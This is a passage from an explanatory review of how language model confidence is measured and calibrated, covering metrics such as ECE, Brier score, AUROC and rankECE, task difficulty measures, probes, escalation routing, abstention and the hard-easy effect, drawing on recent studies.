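# Language model confidence, task difficulty and the reliability of preference predictions

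## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. People use these models to answer questions in medicine, law and programming, and software increasingly acts on the answers before anyone reads them. Some answers are wrong, and they tend to look just like the right ones. Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that a model or method assigns to an answer as its estimated chance of being right. A good confidence score helps people and software decide which answers to act on and which to check first.

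Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with frequency: of all answers that carry 80% confidence, 80% are right. Write $C$ for the confidence of an answer and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration then means

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. As Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, an answer given with 70% confidence turns out to be either right or wrong, and 70% matches neither outcome. Calibration is also separate from accuracy. A weak model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated.

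Weather forecasters were already scoring their probabilities in 1950, but developers of language models rarely report calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration results. The GPT-4 report, published some years earlier, did include them.

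### Where the number comes from

The cheapest source is the model's own output layer. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, it is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores regardless of their quality, so researchers often take the $T$-th root of the product, which gives an average per token. This method needs no model output beyond the answer itself, but it does need the token probabilities, which not all providers make available. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could not get usable probabilities for OpenAI's o3 or for DeepSeek's models.

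Token probability works best as a measure of confidence on multiple-choice questions, where a single letter is the whole answer. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer with different probabilities, and it is unclear how to turn those into one confidence score. Written reasoning can also inflate the probability, because once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is a very likely next token even if the reasoning was bad. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that overconfidence in mathematics was especially pronounced when the estimate used only the tokens of the final answer. Alternatively, the model can verify its own answer in a second step. Appending the verification request to the original response, instead of starting a new prompt, gave similar calibration and cut the token-processing overhead by 88%.

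The text before an answer also affects the probability a model assigns to it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. The average probability rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model writes out when asked. It needs no special access and only a few extra tokens, so it is available for almost any model and task. The values are often crude. Michael and colleagues found that, on questions about life expectancy, 91% of the confidence values from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models (models that write out long chains of working before they answer). Small models can be much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned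 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or not.

Agreement among repeated samples is the expensive option. Run the model $K$ times on the same question, take the most common answer $\hat a$, and use its share of the runs as the confidence:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}].$$

This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it needs $K$ full runs, and for a reasoning model each run includes the whole chain of working, as Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. The estimate is also coarse, since two samples can only give 0.5 or 1. At May 2026 prices, ten samples from Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about two cents per medical exam question, according to *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning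 Trajectories* (2026), or about $20,000 for a million questions. Stopping as soon as the samples agree reduced the number of samples by 60% in a simulation in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026).

The same paper points out that repeated sampling was introduced to raise accuracy by majority vote, and that people only later began to read the vote share as the probability that an answer is right. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and some of these confident errors appear in models from several providers.

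In some settings, a language model's confidence matches how often it is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) grouped sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together, and found that base models (those trained only on text prediction) were very well calibrated. They suggest that text prediction itself encourages calibration. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer in cases where that answer is right 60% of the time. Moving some of that probability to other answers would reduce its prediction error, and training should already have made such an easy improvement, provided the model can anticipate which answer it is about to give. Calibration broke down after instruction tuning by reinforcement learning and when models reasoned step by step, which are the conditions under which most people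 use them.

### Measuring the match

Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and plot the accuracy in each bin against its mean confidence. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. They fall below it where the model is overconfident and above it where the model is underconfident.

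Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N} \left| \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \right|.$$

Here $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $m$. The absolute value discards the direction of the gap, so a separate quantity has to supply it:

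$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

A negative value means the model is underconfident. Overconfidence and ECE can differ sharply. A model that is 20 points too confident on the hard half of a test and 20 points underconfident on the easy half has zero overconfidence overall but an ECE of 0.20, as long as the two halves fall in different bins.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

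$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. The score mixes calibration with something else, though, namely how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. That property is discrimination, and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it on its own:

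$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(C^{+} = C^{-}),$$

where $C^{+}$ is the confidence of a random right answer and $C^{-}$ that of a random wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer, wager that the right one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often you win. Guessing gives 0.5.

### Two models with the same accuracy

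Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.70 to every answer. Model B assigns 0.95 to its correct answers and 0.85 to its incorrect ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.22 |
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.219 |

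Model B's ECE is $0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.29$. Its confidence is badly miscalibrated but perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, which Model A's perfectly calibrated confidence can't do at all. The Brier score is only slightly better for Model A, because Model B's large miscalibration offsets its better discrimination. Milder versions of this extreme example occur in practice. In a benchmark of more than ten methods on six families of reasoning models, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that the best methods for discrimination were often not the best for calibration.

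Whether calibration or ranking matters depends on the decision. If a reviewer has time to check 30% of the answers, only the ranking matters. With Model B, the reviewer can check the lowest-ranked 30% and catch every error. With Model A, the reviewer has to choose answers at random and catches about 30% of the errors.

Suppose a system can either act on an answer or ignore it, and acting gains 1 if the answer is right and loses 4 if it is wrong. Acting has a positive expected gain when $p - 4(1-p) > 0$, that is, when the chance of being right is above 0.80. With Model A, the system never acts and breaks even. Model B's confidence is above 0.80 on every question, so the system always acts and loses 0.5 per question on average. Model B does worse despite ranking its answers perfectly, because the decision treats its confidence as the actual chance of being right. Forecasting the number of errors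 and comparing confidence between two systems also treat confidence this way.

Model B's fault is much easier to fix than Model A's. With some answers already marked right or wrong, we can see that Model B's 0.95 should become 1 and its 0.85 should become 0. Relabelling can't separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence score.

Good calibration alone is weak evidence that a model can avoid errors by declining to answer. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the share became negligible only at 0.95 or above. Most of the published AUROCs they collected for factual questions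 are between 0.70 and 0.85.

Additional samples improve confidence estimates, but the gains are limited. On mathematics tasks, Del and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.71 for stated confidence from a single run and 0.79 for agreement among eight runs. Averaging the two signals over just two runs gave 0.84, which makes better use of compute than eight runs of either alone. On humanities tasks, the same combination reached only 0.75.

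### Why a measured ECE is only an estimate

ECE is the most common of these measures and probably the least stable. Its value depends on the choice of bins. With five bins instead of ten, both of Model B's confidence values fall in the top bin, where the slight underconfidence on right answers offsets part of the overconfidence on wrong ones. This lowers ECE from 0.29 to 0.22 without any change in the model.

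Wide bins hide errors in this way, but narrow bins can make a model look less calibrated than it is. When a bin holds few answers, its accuracy differs from its confidence by chance, and the formula counts every difference as miscalibration. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate the size of this effect for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. For a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, $K$ equal bins and $n$ answers give an expected error of about $K/6n$, although the true error is zero. With ten bins and 200 answers, that is 0.008, equivalent to a gap of about nine percentage points. The bias shrinks as the data grow, so ECE figures from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare. Lane adds that a tiny change in one confidence value can move an answer into a different bin and change ECE abruptly.

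Better bins cannot fully solve this, because when confidence is continuous, nearly every value occurs only once, and a single outcome doesn't give a frequency. Chatterjee and Barber state a theorem that, without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the true ECE, however much data it has.

Their alternative, rankECE, does away with bins. Sort the answers by confidence, take each answer's miss (outcome minus confidence), and multiply it by the miss of its neighbour in the list:

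$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (y_{(i)} - c_{(i)})(y_{(i+1)} - c_{(i+1)}).$$

The subscript $(i)$ marks position in the sorted list. Neighbouring predictions have almost the same confidence, so they share any miscalibration at that level, while the random variation in their outcomes is independent. If the model gives 0.80 where the true rate is 0.60, the outcome minus the confidence averages −0.20, and the product of two neighbouring differences averages 0.04, the square of that gap. Where the model is calibrated, the products average zero.

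On average, rankECE is never higher than the true squared error, and it is much lower only when miscalibration varies sharply between nearby confidence levels. In simulations, and on four sentiment classifiers tested on Amazon and Yelp reviews, it was closer to the reference value than binned estimates were. Estimates with ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers but were erratic for the other two. The classifiers were small text models, so these results are only indirect evidence about language models' stated confidence.

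The measure is on a squared scale, so it should not be compared with an ordinary ECE. Even its square root, which is 0.47 for Model B, can differ from ECE because squaring gives large gaps more weight. Like ECE, the measure also hides the direction of the error, since two negative misses multiply to a positive number. Tied confidences require averaging over all possible orders of the tied answers.

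When models state their confidence, many answers usually share the same value, which makes binning less of a problem. If nearly all values are multiples of 5%, there are at most 21 of these multiples, and each can have its own bin. Michael and colleagues did this only for answers at exactly 1.0, which they put in an eleventh bin alongside ten ordinary ones. The choice of estimator may also matter little when comparing two sources of confidence. In Kim and Kang's experiments, switching between ECE estimators changed the gap between stated confidence and token probability by at most 0.027, while changing the prompt under which they read the token probability changed it by 0.287. That change of prompt reversed which source looked better calibrated in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, so a claim that one source is better calibrated means little unless it specifies the prompt.

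### Predicting what people prefer

Everything so far assumes that somebody can mark an answer right or wrong. For a poem or a piece of advice, there may only be people's preferences. A preference model is trained on people's choices between two answers to predict which answer people will prefer. A reward model is a preference model that scores each answer, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice, usually through the Bradley-Terry model. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. When any of these models chooses between two answers, its choice counts as right if it matches the human choice, and ECE and AUROC apply as before. Grades on a scale need their own scoring rules. Developers use these predictions to train and rank models, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a miscalibrated judge biases the resulting rankings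 and win rates.

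## How is a task's difficulty measured, and which confidence signals follow it?

A problem can be hard for school students and easy for a language model, or hard for most language models and easy for one of them. Whether confidence should fall as a task gets harder therefore depends on whom the task is hard for. Researchers use at least four measures of difficulty, and these disagree enough to affect which confidence signals appear to follow it.

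Experts sometimes rate how difficult problems are for people, but test results provide better data. For example, more than 300 medical students attempted each question in a published set from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Such results are expensive to collect and do not exist for newly written questions.

Population difficulty is the share of a reference group of solvers that gets an item wrong. For a group $M$ of language models and a problem $p$,

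$$D_M(p) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \mathbf{1}[m \text{ answers } p \text{ wrongly}].$$

Difficulty here is the share of models that fail an item, so if six of eight fail, it is 0.75. The weakness of this measure is that it depends on which models are in the group. Replacing two weak models with two strong ones would lower the measured difficulty of many items, even though the items haven't changed.

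Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, tries to separate the item from the solvers. Its simplest member, the Rasch model, gives each solver $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each item $q$ a difficulty $b_q$ on the same scale:

$$P(\text{solver } i \text{ answers item } q \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_q)}}.$$

A solver with ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance on an item of difficulty 3. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that the scale therefore needs an anchor, such as an average item difficulty of zero. More complex versions add parameters for how sharply an item separates strong from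 weak solvers and for the chance of guessing correctly. All versions need many solvers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that item difficulties estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples.

The fourth measure is one model's own failure rate. Run the model $K$ times on the same item and count the wrong answers:

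$$\text{failure rate} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k \text{ is correct}].$$

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) estimated failure rates from 50 attempts per problem for small models and five for a larger one. A model's failure rate also depends on how people use the model, since more reasoning or a majority vote can turn a hard item into an easy one. Of these difficulty measures, the model's own failure rate is the closest to what its confidence should express. If a model fails an item 30% of the time, its confidence on that item should ideally average 70%.

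### How far the measures agree

The most direct study of confidence and difficulty is *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026). It used 500 problems from HARP, a set of competition mathematics questions, and 500 from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), all with human difficulty labels. The study compared these labels with population difficulty, which is how hard the problems were for a reference group of eight open-weight models. The models had 8 to 70 billion parameters and included Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. The Spearman correlation between the two difficulty rankings, which is 1 when rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on the AMC problems.

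So models and people agree somewhat, but not closely, on which problems are hard. Measured difficulty also depends on which models are used, especially on HARP. When Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four, in all 35 possible ways, the two groups' difficulty rankings had a median correlation of 0.818 on AMC but only 0.463 on HARP.

Asking a model how hard people will find a question works poorly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 models exam questions with the correct answers and asked them to estimate the difficulty for students. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with real student results, ranging from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. Old and weak models lowered the average, but the most accurate model, GPT-4.1, reached only 0.44, and GPT-5, which is more capable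 generally, reached 0.34.

Li and colleagues also fitted a Rasch model to the language models' own answers. The difficulties it produced matched the students' results even less well than the models' explicit estimates did. Language models easily answer many questions that students find hard, which leaves few mistakes for ranking the questions by difficulty. The models' explicit estimates agreed with one another more than with the students' results and barely predicted the models' own errors, with AUROCs close to 0.5.

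### Signals that follow population difficulty

Bao and colleagues then asked which signals from a single model rise when a problem is hard for other models. For each model, they computed population difficulty from the other seven models' results. If they had included the model's own result, each of its mistakes would have raised the problem's difficulty, and any signal that detects mistakes would have correlated with difficulty automatically.

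Perturbation inconsistency measures how often a model's answer changes when the wording of the question does. Bao and colleagues prompted a language model to rewrite each problem in seven ways that preserve its meaning, had the tested model answer all seven versions, and compared the answers in pairs. Seven answers make 21 pairs:

$$\text{inconsistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of matching pairs}}{21}.$$

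One HARP problem gives an equation for a complex number $z$ and asks for $z + 6/z$, with five options. Qwen3-8B chose the correct option, E, on the original wording. On the seven rewrites, it chose E twice and A three times, and twice it gave no answer that the software could extract. Missing answers never count as a match, so 4 of the 21 pairs of answers match, one pair of Es and three pairs of As. The inconsistency is the share of pairs that don't match, 17/21 or 0.81. Six of the eight reference models got this problem wrong.

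The missing answers strongly affect this result. If both had been A, there would have been 11 matching pairs and the inconsistency would have been 0.48. This signal may therefore partly reflect trouble with finishing or formatting an answer rather than doubt about the mathematics.

Semantic entropy leaves the question alone and samples several answers to it, again seven in this study. Answers with the same meaning go into one group, and the entropy is computed from the share $p_c$ of answers in each group:

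$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

The entropy of the seven answers is 0 if they all agree, 0.68 if they split four to three, and 1.95 if they all differ. Unlike simple agreement, it also depends on how the answers outside the largest group are spread.

Mean token entropy applies the same formula to the model's next-token probabilities and averages the result over the response. The researchers also recorded solution length in tokens. The table gives the average correlation of each signal with population difficulty, first for all problems and then only for those the tested model answered correctly.

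| Signal | HARP, all | AMC, all | HARP, correct only | AMC, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inconsistency | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.423 | 0.550 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.508 | 0.398 | 0.476 |
| Solution length | 0.573 | 0.489 | 0.481 | 0.588 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.236 | 0.262 | 0.150 | 0.133 |

The exact order of the top three signals means little, because Bao and colleagues had inconsistency and semantic entropy for only four models per dataset and the other two signals for all eight. But the gap between the top three and token entropy is large, probably because token entropy averages over every token, including formatting and phrasing, so it can be high when a model might word a step in several ways but still reach the same answer. Solution length does about as well as the two sampling methods without requiring their seven additional runs.

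Asking the models directly gave correlations in between. Their ratings of a problem's difficulty on a five-point scale correlated with population difficulty at 0.466 on HARP and 0.390 on AMC. Their stated confidence, reversed so that high values mean doubt, correlated with it at 0.386 and 0.293. Outside mathematics, inconsistency correlated with difficulty at 0.24 to 0.48 in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks (reading comprehension, deductive logic and general knowledge). The correlation between token entropy and difficulty changed sign in several of these combinations.

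Bao and colleagues read the correct-only columns as evidence that the signals carry information about difficulty beyond whether the model is right. The signals do carry information beyond whether a single answer is right, but one correct answer doesn't show that a model can reliably solve the problem. Qwen3-8B got the complex-number problem right in its original wording but on only two of seven rewrites, so low confidence was appropriate. The signals may just track the model's own failure rate, which resembles that of other models. Ruling this out would require comparing problems that the model solves equally often over many attempts.

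Another of their examples shows the difference between confidence in an item and confidence in an answer. On an easy HARP problem about a square root, Qwen3-8B answered the original wording incorrectly and all seven rewrites correctly. Inconsistency across the rewrites was zero, which fit the problem's low difficulty but gave no sign that the model's original answer was wrong.

### Why the hardest items are not the best to escalate

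A difficulty signal can help route questions between models. A cheap model answers most of them and passes the hard ones to a stronger, more expensive model. The benefit of passing on a question depends on how much more likely the stronger model is to answer it correctly, so the hardest questions are not always the best ones to send. If both models would fail, passing the question on only adds cost.

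Bao and colleagues measured this on 200 AMC problems, comparing GPT-5.4 with the average of two small models, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4-14B.

| Difficulty band | Small models' accuracy | GPT-5.4 accuracy | Change from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest (33 problems) | 0% | 33% | 33 points better |
| Hard (35 problems) | 23% | 69% | 46 points better |
| Easy (37 problems) | 61% | 92% | 31 points better |
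| Easiest (95 problems) | 100% | 94% | 6 points worse |

The small models' accuracy of exactly 0% and exactly 100% in the outer bands suggests that their own answers helped to define the bands. If so, the loss on the easiest problems was unavoidable, since nothing can improve on a perfect score. The peak in the middle is still what the Rasch model predicts. For a weak model with ability $\theta_w$ and a strong one with ability $\theta_s$, the gain from escalating an item of difficulty $b$ is

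$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_s - b)}} - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_w - b)}},$$

which is largest when $b$ is halfway between the two abilities. With abilities of −1 and 2, escalation gains 64 percentage points at difficulty 0.5 but only 11 points at difficulty 4, where both models usually fail, or at −3, where both usually succeed. It follows that a stronger expensive model shifts the best items to escalate towards the hard end.

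Bao and colleagues therefore tested a rule that escalates a question only when the cheap model's consistency lies between two thresholds. They used GPT-5.5 as the strong model, set the thresholds on 30 questions from each of four datasets, and tested the rule on 280 others. Accuracy was 0.29 to 4.36 percentage points higher than with the best alternative at the same budget, which in three of four cases was choosing questions at random. The smallest gain is less than one question out of 280. The largest, about 12 questions, came from Phi-4 with a budget of 20%, where the rule reached 76.4% accuracy and random routing reached 72.1%. Thirty questions is very little data for choosing two thresholds, so the rule might do better with more, but these results are weak evidence that the extra runs are worth their cost.

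### Difficulty inside the model

All of these signals come from a model's output. Researchers can also look for signs of difficulty in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. They usually use a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, which they fit to predict some quantity and then test on new problems.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on up to 60 models. The best probe's predictions correlated with human difficulty at 0.88 on AMC problems and 0.81 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems whose difficulty labels come from language models' attempts, the best correlation was 0.58. Probes trained on larger models predicted human difficulty better, but model size helped little on GSM8K.

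The GSM8K and AMC results don't by themselves show that models represent what people find hard better than what models find hard, because the two datasets contain different problems. The GSM8K problems are all fairly easy, which alone could lower the correlation. The later study by Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues removes this confound by using the same AMC problems for both targets. Its probes recovered human difficulty with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64.

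This gap is less striking than it looks, for two reasons. First, a weighted count of the words in each problem predicts human difficulty at 0.72 to 0.74 without a language model, so much of the probe's success could come from vocabulary and topic. Second, a success rate from five attempts can take only six values, which makes it a much noisier target than a score based on thousands of students. This noise probably explains some of the shortfall, but not all of it, because the small models' probes reached only 0.64 even with 50 attempts per problem.

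The gap between the two correlations widened with more reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the correlation for its own success rate fell from 0.58 at the low reasoning setting to 0.40 at the high setting, while the correlation for human difficulty barely changed. The model also wrote longer solutions to problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them. Its own success rate was harder to extract than human difficulty, but at every reasoning setting the probe for it predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty scores did.

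Training can also make the two kinds of difficulty diverge. Lugoloobi and Russell tracked Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during reinforcement learning on mathematics and found that probes for human difficulty held steady or improved, while probes for the GSM8K labels lost up to half their performance in some layers. Those labels describe how hard the problems were for an earlier group of models, so we would expect them to fit the model less well as it changes.

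A probe can also estimate difficulty at each token of a response. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained one on hand-graded mathematics problems and then applied it token by token. Tokens with high difficulty scores often did not have high entropy. The evidence is limited because it comes from case studies, but it is consistent with the low correlations that Bao and colleagues found for token entropy.

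### Two kinds of confidence, and what drives abstention

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found only a weak correlation between stated confidence and token probability in 30 open-weight models. On eight classification tasks, where the answer comes from a fixed list, the correlation across individual questions averaged 0.135. This suggests that the two don't both measure how sure a model is. Averages over whole tasks and models correlated at 0.483, so comparing averages overstates how closely the two match on individual questions.

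Stated confidence follows difficulty poorly, largely because it varies so little. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a lossy channel, in which many internal states lead to the same written score. Greater spread in the scores was associated with a higher correlation, but also with larger differences between stated confidence and token probability. Flattering, critical or irrelevant remarks in the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token probability.

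The two measures seemed to agree better on easier tasks, but the evidence is weak. Across the eight tasks, the slope relating accuracy to agreement was 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.84 to 1.56. The slope became statistically significant only when the researchers excluded one outlying task, a quiz about humorous misspellings of names.

Neither measure necessarily affects what a model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for such an effect in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, and the researchers recorded the token probability of each chosen option, rescaled to improve its calibration. They then asked the same questions with an added option to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. They measured each question's difficulty by GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options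 shuffled.

GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.77. Difficulty, based on GPT-4o's record on the item, also predicted abstention, but much less well, and the effect of difficulty was marginal once the statistical model included confidence ($p = 0.053$). With all predictors included, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor, including the question's subject and phrasing.

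The researchers tested for causation in Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could edit. They computed the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new ones. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest edit towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest edit towards high confidence. However, the researchers had defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The edit may therefore have acted partly on the tendency to abstain itself, which makes the experiment a weaker test of the effect of confidence alone.

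The researchers collected stated confidence in a separate step, and it correlated with the token-based measure at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was worse than the token-based measure at predicting whether an answer was right, but in all four models tested it helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probability. So stated confidence can reflect something that affects a model's behaviour without being a good estimate of its accuracy.

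### Should confidence follow population difficulty at all?

On the Rasch scale, a typical reference model with ability 0 has a 12% chance of solving an item of difficulty 2, and a much stronger model with ability 4 has an 88% chance. The stronger model should be 88% confident, and it would be underconfident if it lowered its confidence because most other models fail. A high correlation between confidence and population difficulty therefore does not prove good calibration, and for a model well above its reference group it could be a sign of poor calibration.

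One response is to adjust for ability. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, compare a model's stated chance of error with the chance that the Rasch model assigns to it, given its ability and the item's difficulty. Write $e_{iq}$ for the Rasch error probability of model $i$ on item $q$ and $\hat c_{iq}$ for the error probability that the model states. Their latent confidence alignment error (LCAE) is the cross-entropy between the two, averaged over $Q$ items:

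$$\text{LCAE}_i = -\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left[e_{iq}\ln \hat c_{iq} + (1 - e_{iq})\ln(1 - \hat c_{iq})\right].$$

Suppose the Rasch error probability for an item is 0.27. A stated error probability of 0.27 scores 0.58 on that item, and one of 0.01 scores 1.25. Lower is better, but even perfect agreement doesn't give zero, and the lowest possible score depends on the model's ability and the items' difficulty. This makes small differences between models of different ability hard to interpret.

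LCAE can differ widely even between models of similar ability. Chen and colleagues tested 20 models on 100 difficult medical questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had abilities of 1.68 and 1.45, but their LCAEs were 1.06 and 4.13. A value as high as 4 requires stated error probabilities very close to 0 or 1 on many items where the Rasch model's prediction is near the opposite extreme or near 0.5.

Telling the models how often the whole group would fail each item reduced LCAE by 0.67 on average. Asking them to reflect on their answers had no significant effect overall, though it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's LCAE to 5.87. The improvement from the difficulty information may partly reflect copying, because the numbers given to the models came from the same Rasch fit as the target, and a model could lower its LCAE just by repeating them.

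The larger problem is that LCAE does not depend on whether the answer was right. For example, a model of average ability may have learned an obscure fact that answers an item on which its Rasch error probability is 0.88. If it answers correctly and states a 5% chance of error, its Brier score is 0.0025, which is almost perfect, but its LCAE on that item is about 2.6. The Rasch model represents everything a model has learned as a single ability, so LCAE counts confidence based on special knowledge as overconfidence.

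How much this matters depends on how often models have such knowledge of their own strengths. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. The other model's activations usually worked about as well. The models they compared, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a signal that predicts one model's success mostly predicts the other's too.

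They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In mathematics, a model's own activations still had no advantage. On factual questions, they had a modest advantage in every comparison, and it grew in the later layers of the network, as one would expect if it came from retrieving a particular fact. Confidence that follows shared difficulty may therefore lose little information for mathematics problems and models of similar strength, but for factual questions it would discard information about the model's own memory.

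## Does stated confidence fall as fast as accuracy when tasks get harder?

If a model's accuracy falls from 90% on one test to 60% on a harder one, its average confidence should fall by 30 points too. Human confidence usually falls by less. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Most language models also show this effect, some far more strongly than others.

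Michael and colleagues tested 11 models for the effect. Five were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and six were chat models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan and listed where they later departed from it. They report that stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%. Weighting their results for six question sets by the number of questions gives lower figures, 81% and 72%, but the same 9-point gap.

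The gap varies a lot between question sets. The table gives averages over the 11 models, with overconfidence in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT reading passages | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
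| LSAT logic puzzles | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval (lifespan estimates) | 751 | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval (rating supplied answers) | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 |

Models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. HaluEval is a special case because the models only rated answers the researchers supplied. About half of those answers were deliberately false, which fixed the accuracy at 52%.

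The LSAT row combines two groups of models that performed very differently. Four models (DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) solved 96% of the puzzles on average, with 94% confidence. The other seven solved 37%, with 78% confidence. The groups therefore differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 points in confidence on the same puzzles. The sample is small and selective because it includes only questions to which every model gave a usable response, which cut the LSAT set from 230 puzzles to 86.

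### A test with known odds

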